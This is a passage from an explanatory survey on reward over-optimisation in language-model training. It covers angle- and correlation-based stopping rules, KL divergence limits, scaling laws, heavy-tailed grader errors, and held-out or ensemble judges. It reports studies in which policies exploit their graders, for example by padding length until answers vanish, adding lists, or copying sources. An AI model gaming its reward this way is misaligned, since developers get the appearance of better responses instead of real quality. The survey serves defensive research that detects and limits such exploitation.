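With the stopping rule, the true reward never dropped, although numerical errors left 320 cases without a result. Exact steepest ascent required too much computation because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states. The researchers approximated it with two standard forms of regularised optimisation, and the choice between them made little difference. They could give the rule the correct angle between the two rewards because they had generated both, but a developer with a learned grader doesn't know that angle.

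Stopping safely sacrificed a lot of true reward, with average losses ranging from about 10% in the random processes to about 44% in the cliff grids. In the random processes the median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the average. In the cliff grids, even the median was over 40%.

The rule often lost reward even when there was a drop to avoid. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the cases with a drop, and it implies that stopping increases true reward only if the drop exceeds about 21% of the full range of true reward. The line fits loosely, explaining 23% of the variance. They conclude that the rule is most suitable where avoiding a drop is essential.

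They also prove an upper bound on the reward lost compared with the best possible policy. In the three-response example, the bound is 0.76 and the actual loss is 0.17. Even the untrained policy loses only 0.43, so the bound gives no useful information there.

### Choosing the angle

If $\theta$ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. In the three-response example, the true angle is 28°. A developer who sets $\theta$ to 10° gets a threshold of 0.17 times the proxy's length. The slope along the edge is 0.19 times that length, which is above the threshold, so training continues to the end and the true reward falls from 0.83 to 0.70, as it would with no rule.

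Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind the proxy, or directly from expert judgement. They also outline a procedure in which, whenever the rule would stop training, the developer collects better information about the true reward, lowers $\theta$ accordingly and continues training. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the bound shrinks to zero, but they did not test it with human judgements.

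A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, objected to the whole idea of a bounded angle in response to a post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. The commenter argued that the usual failures are failures of generalisation, and gave the example of a bounty on dead snakes. Officials offered the bounty to reduce the number of snakes, but it led people to farm them. Once there were farms, the number of dead snakes no longer tracked what the officials wanted even approximately, and no bound based on earlier behaviour would have helped.

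The theorem's guarantee can cover some errors of this kind. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses and the proxy scores all but one correctly. It scores that one five standard deviations above the mean, when the correct score is three below. The angle between the two rewards is only 14°, so a bound of 15° covers the error, even though the response the proxy scores highest may be the worst of all.

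The difficulty is finding out that the angle is 14°. A random check of the responses, like a reward model's validation accuracy, would probably miss the one bad score and give an estimate close to zero. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the estimate of $\theta$, which will tend to be too small when the exploit is rare.

### From angles to correlations

Another commenter on the post warned that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike steepest ascent over occupancy measures. Even if the two were similar, the geometry would suit text poorly because the angle gives every possible response equal weight. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. The angle and the length of the projected proxy would therefore depend almost entirely on how the two rewards score text that no policy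 will ever produce. Karwowski and colleagues note that sampling can approximate occupancy measures, but that the estimates may take a lot of computation and be noisy.

A natural correction is to weight each response by how often the starting policy gives it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does this by defining a good proxy as one whose scores have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The correlation is the cosine of an angle between the two rewards, with frequent behaviour counting for more. People can estimate it by judging a sample of the starting policy's responses, but it places almost no limit on errors in responses that the policy rarely gives.

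The correlation also shows how cautious the rule of Karwowski and colleagues would be. For a prompt with many equally likely responses and normally distributed proxy scores, steepest ascent removes responses starting with the lowest-scoring, and a short calculation gives the point at which the rule stops. The last column compares the result with best-of-n sampling.

| $\theta$ | Correlation | Responses removed at the stop | Rise in average proxy score | Best-of-n with a similar rise |
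|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 85% | 1.9 standard deviations | n of about 22 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 40% | 1.1 standard deviations | n between 4 and 5 |
| 66° | 0.40 | 3% | 0.5 standard deviations | Less than n = 2 |

Unless the grader is very accurate, the rule permits less optimisation than a developer could get by sampling a handful of responses and keeping the best.

Later work uses the correlation to set a penalty during training, in place of a stopping point. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the $\chi^2$ divergence between the occupancy measures of the trained and base policies. For a single response $y$ to a prompt, with starting policy $\pi_0$, this is

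$$\chi^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}-1 .$$

They proved that this objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and training a language model from human feedback, penalising occupancy measures gave higher true reward than penalising action distributions, which is the usual practice with language models.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Let $z$ be the rise in average proxy score since the start of training, in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores. If the policy gives only responses that the starting policy could also give, the true reward has risen by at least

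$$r\,z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-z^2},$$

in standard deviations of the true reward under the starting policy. This has the same geometry as the stopping rule. The policy gets credit for movement along the proxy's direction and pays for movement sideways. Karwowski and colleagues had derived a penalty of the same form from the unweighted angle. In the three-response example, with the correct correlation of 0.88, the bound is 0.64 when the policy reaches the edge and 0.32 at the end. A developer could compute it at each checkpoint and keep the one where it is highest.

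Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. For the language model, that value was $r = 0.4$. In that test, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an eight-billion-parameter model stood in for the true reward. Their method had a better worst-case return than training against an ensemble of reward models, but the worst-case return is computed from an assumed correlation and may be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

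The bound also becomes useless at the distances that training typically moves language models from their starting point. It is positive only if $z$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and $\chi^2$ is at least $e^{D}-1$, where $D$ is the KL divergence in nats. One of the 2020 summarisation policies ended 18 nats from its start, so its $\chi^2$ was at least 66 million. Even with a correlation of 0.99, its average score would have had to rise by more than 1,100 standard deviations to make the bound positive. With a correlation of 0.87 and a more plausible rise of two standard deviations, the bound stops being positive by 2.8 nats. Quality may still be higher than at the start beyond that distance, but a developer has to measure the policy itself to find out.

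## Setting a limit on optimisation before the run

The angle-based rule protects against every reward within its bound, so it usually stops training long before quality would peak. A developer who wants more of the available gain can set a limit using evidence of how quality usually changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. The limit is normally a maximum KL divergence, fixed before the run, and training stops when the policy reaches it. Forecasting where quality will peak is difficult, and most attempts start from two formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022.

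### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 series, which are old and small by current standards. The prompts were written instructions. In each of 100,000 comparisons, the response labelled as preferred was the one that the six-billion-parameter gold grader scored higher. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and separately by best-of-n sampling. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled them to a standard deviation of one.

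The formulas use the square root of the divergence, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. With two equally likely responses, raising the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.020 nats, and raising it to 0.7, twice as far, gives 0.082 nats. In the reinforcement learning runs, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

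The gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

for reinforcement learning and best-of-n respectively. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient of the same name. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much quality each unit of distance brings at first, and $\beta$ measures how fast that return shrinks. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

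The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They picked it over several alternatives because it fitted and extrapolated better, but it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. A version with a finite initial slope, $d(\alpha-\beta\log(1+d))$, extrapolated substantially worse.

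### Where the peaks lie

Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the best place to stop. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=\beta d^*.$$

For best-of-n it is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

A caption in the 2022 paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

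If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ for a reinforcement learning run, the gold score peaks at $d^*=e\approx2.72$, a divergence of $(d^*)^2\approx7.4$ nats, with a gain of 1.36 standard deviations of the gold score. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n, the peak is at $d^*=2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt.

If the policy stops at $c$ times the best distance $d^*$, the share of the peak gain it keeps doesn't depend on the coefficients. Substituting $d=c\,d^*$ gives a share of $c(1-\log c)$ under the formula for reinforcement learning and $c(2-c)$ under the formula for best-of-n.

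| Distance, relative to the peak | Divergence, relative to the peak | Gain kept, reinforcement learning | Gain kept, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% | 0% |

In the reinforcement learning example, a policy that stops at half the best distance has moved 1.8 nats and keeps 85% of the gain. One that runs to twice the best distance has moved 30 nats and keeps 61%, and by 55 nats the whole gain is gone. Distance grew roughly in proportion to steps, so about the same percentages apply to training for half or twice the ideal time. If the forecast could be off by a factor of two either way, setting the limit too low loses less of the gain than setting it too high.

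Best-of-n looks more fragile in the table, but few developers could overshoot that far. In the example above, twice the best distance corresponds to 25 nats, which requires about 200 billion samples per prompt. At 60,000 samples, the largest number in the 2022 experiment, the gain is still 93% of its peak.

### Estimating the limit from a pilot run

Nobody knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$ before training, and the proxy's own scores can't supply them. The developer needs a pilot run with some trusted measurement of quality, such as human comparisons converted to a consistent scale. Dividing the reinforcement learning formula by $d$ gives

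$$\frac{R}{d}=\alpha-\beta\log d,$$

which is a straight line in $\log d$, so two measurements are enough to fit it.

Suppose that the true coefficients are again 1 and 0.5, and that the developer measures quality at 1 nat and at 4 nats. The gains are 1.00 and 1.31, and the line through them correctly predicts a peak at 7.4 nats. If the second measurement is 0.1 too low, the predicted peak moves to 4.5 nats, and if it is 0.1 too high, the predicted peak moves to 14.5 nats. The prediction is this sensitive because the peak's position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$.

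The curve is flat near its peak, so small errors in the predicted peak matter little. Stopping at 4.5 nats would keep 97% of the peak gain, and stopping at 14.5 nats would keep 93%. But a larger error, such as a second measurement that was 0.3 too high, would put the predicted peak beyond 150 nats, where the policy would be much worse than before training. A pilot run is therefore a poor basis for setting a limit far beyond the largest divergence at which quality was measured.

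A pilot's result also carries over to some changes of set-up better than to others. Gao and colleagues found that a policy of six billion parameters had less to gain from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same divergence. This suggests that a small policy may be enough for the pilot, although they compared only two sizes. Changing the grader does move the peak. In their reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the peak.

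A divergence limit taken from best-of-n doesn't suit reinforcement learning. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while reinforcement learning builds each change on the last and needs far more divergence for the same improvement. A developer who used the best-of-n peak as the limit would stop a reinforcement learning run too soon. The two methods look more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning starts with a wider gap between the scores and eventually peaks at a higher gold score.

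### Penalties and early stopping

Developers can subtract a KL penalty from the reward, as in the 2020 summarisation experiment, instead of stopping the run at a limit. The divergence then tends to level off on its own. Gao and colleagues tried penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At every strength, a penalised policy that settled at some divergence had about the same gold score as an unpenalised policy passing through that divergence.

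In this sense the penalty acted like early stopping, but stopping is more practical. One unpenalised run passes through every divergence up to its end, so the developer can save checkpoints along the way and choose among them later. A penalised run that has levelled off provides no checkpoints beyond that divergence, so a developer who set the penalty too high has to train again.

At any given divergence, the proxy score was higher with the penalty than without it, but the gold score was no higher. A developer who compared penalty settings by proxy reward at equal divergence would therefore mistake the extra reward for a real improvement.

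Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their optimiser, PPO, also has an implicit penalty that keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting point. They could not explain why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. The result therefore does not establish that penalties never improve the trade-off between divergence and quality.

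### The same curve without a separate grader

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without first training a reward model. It uses the reward-model loss from the summarisation work but replaces the score with

$$b\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

so the policy serves as its own reward model. The coefficient $b$ has the role of a KL penalty, and a small value lets the policy move far.

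*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests whether such training also over-optimises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of the coefficient. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts, and the policies' win rates took the place of the gold score.

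Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The smallest policies over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In runs with a loose limit on divergence, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after a quarter of a pass through the data. They had not yet seen any preference pair twice, so memorising repeated pairs can't explain the decline.

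The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in quality as $d$ increases, but they can't settle the exact shape of the curve. The shape matters if a developer overshoots. At twice the best distance, 61% of the gain remains under the reinforcement learning formula and none remains under the best-of-n formula.

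Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether they could locate the peak from ordinary training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the policy's accuracy at picking the preferred response of a pair had little or no correlation with its win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly correlated, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more useful. A developer using these methods still needs to evaluate the generated responses.

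### How the limit grows with the number of comparisons

A grader trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation, but the 2022 experiment didn't establish how much more. Its coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposed that the useful divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

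The theory uses a simplified world. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given response is a candidate answer to a prompt with probability $p$, so a high $p$ means that comparisons made for one prompt are informative about many others. The developer has $M$ comparisons, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point on average. The expected gain in gold reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

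$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and takes the smaller result. One bound comes from the divergence. The starting policy picks responses independently of their rewards, so the rewards it receives follow the same normal distribution. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by $\Delta$ requires a divergence of at least $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, and shifting the whole distribution achieves this minimum. A policy limited to $K$ nats of divergence can therefore gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is four standard deviations for 8 nats.

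The other bound comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The developer has learned nothing about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. For a typical prompt, at most about $2pM$ of the compared responses are candidates. Even a policy that always found the best of them would gain no more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$, because the expected maximum of that many normal draws is no larger. The extra 1 in the theorem covers prompts for which no compared response is a candidate.

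Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, a larger divergence budget no longer raises the ceiling. The paper also describes a dataset that comes fairly close to the ceiling. It contains comparisons between every pair of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveal their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, the developer can rank 774 responses, and choosing the best one uses up to $\log 774$, or 6.7 nats. The table gives both figures for $p=1$, the most favourable case.

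| Comparisons | Divergence usable with the all-pairs dataset | Divergence beyond which the ceiling is flat | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.3 nats | 8.7 nats | 4.2 standard deviations |
| 30,000 | 5.5 nats | 11.0 nats | 4.7 standard deviations |
| 300,000 | 6.7 nats | 13.3 nats | 5.2 standard deviations |

With 300,000 comparisons, the theory thus suggests a budget between 6.7 and 13.3 nats. This wide range also depends on $p$, which nobody can measure directly. If $p$ were 0.01, the range would be 2.0 to 8.7 nats. The growth rate is more useful than these figures. Ten times as many comparisons add between 1.2 and 2.3 nats to the budget whatever the value of $p$, so a developer who has found a good limit with one dataset shouldn't raise it much after buying a larger one.

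The theorem limits how much a policy can gain, but it doesn't by itself imply that quality will fall. The proof that this ceiling is nearly attainable uses a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Any policy's expected gold reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so optimising the proxy harder can't lower expected gold reward. With that ideal proxy, quality would level off and stay there. The paper warns that a budget growing faster than $\log(pM)$ risks over-optimisation, but the risk comes from the ways a trained reward model falls short of the ideal proxy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

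The experiments tested how the best attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. A gold grader of 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on subsets of different sizes. They applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score along each curve. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for one in $M$.

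However, a curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than the theory's curve when the labels for that proxy were noisy. Paired tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. Overall, the experiment gives strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but only weak evidence that they follow the square root of the logarithm.

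These fits also concern the peak's height, but a stopping limit depends on its position. Best-of-n with 8,192 samples reaches only about 8 nats, short of the 13.3 at which the ceiling would flatten if $p$ were 1. The researchers got similar results by reweighting sampled responses, an idealised form of training with a KL penalty, but they trained no policies and leave that, along with human preferences, to future work. Because reinforcement learning uses divergence less efficiently than best-of-n, a trained policy may need more nats than this theory suggests to reach the same gain.

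### A limit borrowed from another set-up

All these forecasts assume that optimisation helps at first. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) describe a run in which it did harm almost from the start. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a divergence penalty, and measured its accuracy on 84 held-out questions at three early checkpoints.

| Step (of 476) | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Correct answers (of 84) |
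|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 37 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 28 |

Accuracy fell from 50% to 33% while the logged divergence stayed below 0.01. By the end of the run, accuracy was 7% on a larger set of 320 questions.

Sahoo and Shenk's proxy was a formula, not a learned grader. It rewards citations, legal jargon and length, and gives no credit for a correct answer. A reward model trained on preferences would normally have some connection with correctness, so the run is a poor guide to how soon a learned grader fails. Much of the damage also came from a limit of 256 tokens per response. The formula kept rewarding length beyond that limit, so responses grew until they reached it, and the final line, where the answer belonged, was often missing. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%.

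The tiny divergence is also misleading. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy that has moved $K$ nats can't have changed the probability of any outcome by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$. If the logged values were nats per response, the policy's true accuracy could have changed by at most 2 percentage points by step 15 and 6 by step 45, so it could have fallen by at most 8 points between them, but the measured fall was 17. With only 84 questions, chance could account for the difference. It is more likely that the logged values are averages per token, though Sahoo and Shenk don't specify the unit. Responses averaged 136 tokens near the start of training and could not exceed 256, so 0.0073 nats per token would be between 1.0 and 1.9 nats per response.

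On that reading, the policy had moved a modest distance, still far inside any limit a developer would take from the earlier examples. A limit of 7.4 nats would have let the run continue well past step 45, because that figure comes from a grader whose rewards were useful early in training. The best limit for this proxy was close to zero, and only measuring accuracy could have shown that. Developers who compare limits also need to check the units, since for answers of this length a budget per token is more than a hundred times looser than the same number per response.

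### Rare responses with enormous scores

Pinsker's inequality shows that a small divergence limits the loss of quality, at least when quality lies between 0 and 1, as accuracy does. At 0.02 nats per response, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 10 points. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 points, so it no longer rules out any loss. A small divergence also doesn't guarantee that the policy has improved, however much its proxy reward has risen.

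Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for graders whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose one response in a million from the starting policy mistakenly gets a score of at least 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time gains at least about 10 points of average proxy reward, with a divergence from the starting policy of 0.08 nats. Now suppose one response in a trillion gets a score of at least a million. Giving those responses once in 100,000 times adds the same 10 points with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. If the scores continue in this pattern, the policy can reach any amount of proxy reward at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while nearly all its responses stay the same as before training.

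With normally distributed scores this is impossible. The shifting argument in the previous proof applies to the proxy too, so a gain of 10 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's expected quality grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. They acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice, and the declines in the 2022 experiment are consistent with that.

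They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary generated responses looked approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from the larger model. Putting the best one they found in 1% of responses would have used 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The tests therefore found no sign that these two graders were prone to this failure, but they don't cover later graders or stronger searches.

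A bounded score prevents the failure, and rubric judges that score from 0 to 1 already have one. But a bound doesn't protect against ordinary exploitation. In the legal experiment, Sahoo and Shenk bounded the formula by capping each feature at three standard deviations from its starting average, and the policy still learned to fill its responses until there was no room for an answer.

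## Choosing what to hold out

A divergence limit can't show whether training is still improving the responses, so developers also have to measure the policy during the run. The most useful held-out signals make different mistakes from the training grader. If a signal overrates the same responses as the grader, the policy raises both scores at once, and their agreement looks like evidence that the responses are improving. The table lists five options, from least to most independent of the training grader. The delays are rough estimates for a few hundred responses.

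| Held-out signal | What it detects | What it misses | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training grader on new prompts | Memorised prompts | All of the grader's own errors | One grader call per response | Minutes |
| Grader trained on the other half of the labels | Errors due to too few labels | Labellers' biases and errors from shared pretraining | Half the labels and a second training run | Minutes, once trained |
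| Grader from another model family | Errors peculiar to one model or one set of labels | Errors common to language models | One call per response, often to a larger model | Minutes to hours |
| Fresh human comparisons | Faults that a reader notices | Labellers' biases and claims they can't check | Paid work at every checkpoint | Days to weeks |
| Tasks with verified answers | Loss of correctness | Everything the answer key doesn't cover | High to build, low to reuse | Minutes to hours |

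### A calculation with shared error

Suppose the training grader scores each of the starting policy's responses as $q+s+e_1$ and the held-out grader scores it as $q+s+e_2$, where $q$ is the response's true quality. Both graders share the error $s$, such as a bias toward long answers, while the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are specific to each grader. These four variables are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. True quality has variance 1, and each error has variance 0.5.

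Now select responses that score 2 points above average on the training grader. Its score has variance 2, and each part contributes to the 2 points in proportion to its own variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[q]=\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2=1.0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}[e_1]=\tfrac{0.5}{2}\times 2=0.5 .$$

Nothing has selected for $e_2$, so it still averages zero. The held-out score therefore rises by $1.0+0.5=1.5$, while true quality rises by 1.0.

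The held-out curve looks healthy because it climbs steadily and shows three quarters of the proxy gain. A developer can see the half-point gap between the two gains, which is $e_1$, and will probably take the rest as real, although a third of it is shared error. More scores from the same two graders wouldn't reveal this, because the scores would look exactly as they do now if quality had variance 1.5 and there were no shared error.

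Quality never falls in this calculation, so the shared error only exaggerates the gain. When quality does fall, shared error also delays the warning, because if that error is still growing when quality peaks, the held-out score keeps rising. The next table applies this to the earlier hypothetical run with the closing assurances, assuming that a held-out grader shares one third or two thirds of the training grader's error on unseen prompts.

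| Training step | True quality | Held-out score, one third shared | Held-out score, two thirds shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

When one third of the error is shared, the held-out score peaks at step 300, one checkpoint late. When two thirds is shared, the score never falls, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint picks step 400.

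Heavier-tailed shared errors do more damage. The variance of $s$ is still about 0.5 if both graders add 10 points to one response in 200 and nothing to the others. The table compares the two kinds of error when a developer keeps only the responses with the highest proxy scores.

| Responses kept | Held-out gain, normal error | Quality gain, normal error | Held-out gain, rare large error | Quality gain, rare large error |
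|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Top 1% | 2.8 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.5% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.0 |

Responses that both graders overrate are rare and seem harmless under light selection, but they make up almost all of the responses selected under heavy selection. The quality gain then disappears while the held-out score rises sharply. The gap between the two graders' scores also closes, because nearly all of the remaining proxy gain comes from errors that both graders make.

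Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavy tails, the average quality of responses above a score threshold returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. They looked for heavy tails in each reward model separately, so their results can't show whether two graders make their largest errors on the same responses.

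### New prompts and split labels

The training grader's score on new prompts measures only the prompt gap, the part of the proxy gain that comes from memorising training prompts. It is worth computing because it takes little effort, but the prompts should resemble real use. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that its reward model's scores on held-out prompts predicted much more improvement than crowdworkers reported. A good part of the discrepancy arose because the held-out prompts were conversations that other models had already partly written, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the policies from the start. When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' conversations with the same reward model, the predictions came closer to the human results.

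The same Anthropic team ran the split-label experiment that Lambert describes, using reward models of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. To make scores from the two halves of the data comparable, they first subtracted each model's average score on a common set of responses.

The two scores eventually diverged in every case, though larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues take the divergence as a sign that the policy was exploiting its training grader, but they call the experiments inconclusive because both graders may fail in the same way.

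A divergence between the graders also doesn't identify the best checkpoint. In the calculation with normal errors, the gap grows as soon as the proxy score starts to rise, even though quality rises throughout. The gap shows that exploitation has begun, but over-optimisation may start much later or not at all.

Splitting the labels has fairly small drawbacks. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for a reward model's accuracy on their helpfulness data. If their logarithm is natural, the formula implies that halving the number of comparisons lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. The developer also has to train a second model, but each later evaluation takes only minutes.

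### Reward models with a common origin

Anthropic's two graders in each comparison had the same kind of pretraining, which may have given them similar blind spots. To measure the effect of shared pretraining, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

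The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation pairs. The largest averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on optimised responses. When one model picked the best of n samples, models from the same pretraining run also overrated its choices, while models from other runs scored them significantly lower. Reinforcement learning widened these differences. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that Anthropic's split may therefore have understated the exploitation.

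Work on ensembles is also relevant to this question, because a group of graders can protect a policy from errors only if its members don't all make them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They combined the scores conservatively, either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. A seven-billion-parameter gold grader supplied the labels, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

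With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 samples, both conservative methods prevented over-optimisation, but a plain average did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative methods also needed a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which removed much of the improvement.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and were less optimistic. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, an ensemble with varied pretraining won 90% of comparisons against the starting policy, compared with 85% for a single reward model. But they also found five exploits that whole ensembles rewarded. About 8% of answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, compared with roughly 50% of answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for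 factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Another reward model of the same kind, held out from training, would probably have rewarded these changes too.

The choice of labels may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Every member of an ensemble can learn the same mistaken preference from human labels, and an experiment with a gold grader can't reproduce that.

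Eisenstein and colleagues also compared two held-out graders on the same policies. One was a larger T5 model that they had trained on the same preference data as the training graders. The other was PaLM-2, a prompted general language model not trained on those labels. Under PaLM-2, the win rate fell in more cases as the policy moved away from its starting point. This supports choosing a held-out grader that differs from the training graders in both pretraining and labels.

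### Judges from other model families

These experiments are old, and their reward models were tiny by current standards. Developers today usually hold out a large language model from another company as the judge, but recent research gives reasons to doubt how independent such a judge is.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compares the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors were random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even across companies and architectures. Models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. A held-out judge should therefore differ in origin from both the policy and the training grader.

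Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 language questions on which 100 people had each given an answer. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then $k$ judges carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

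Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges on pairs of responses where the better one was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

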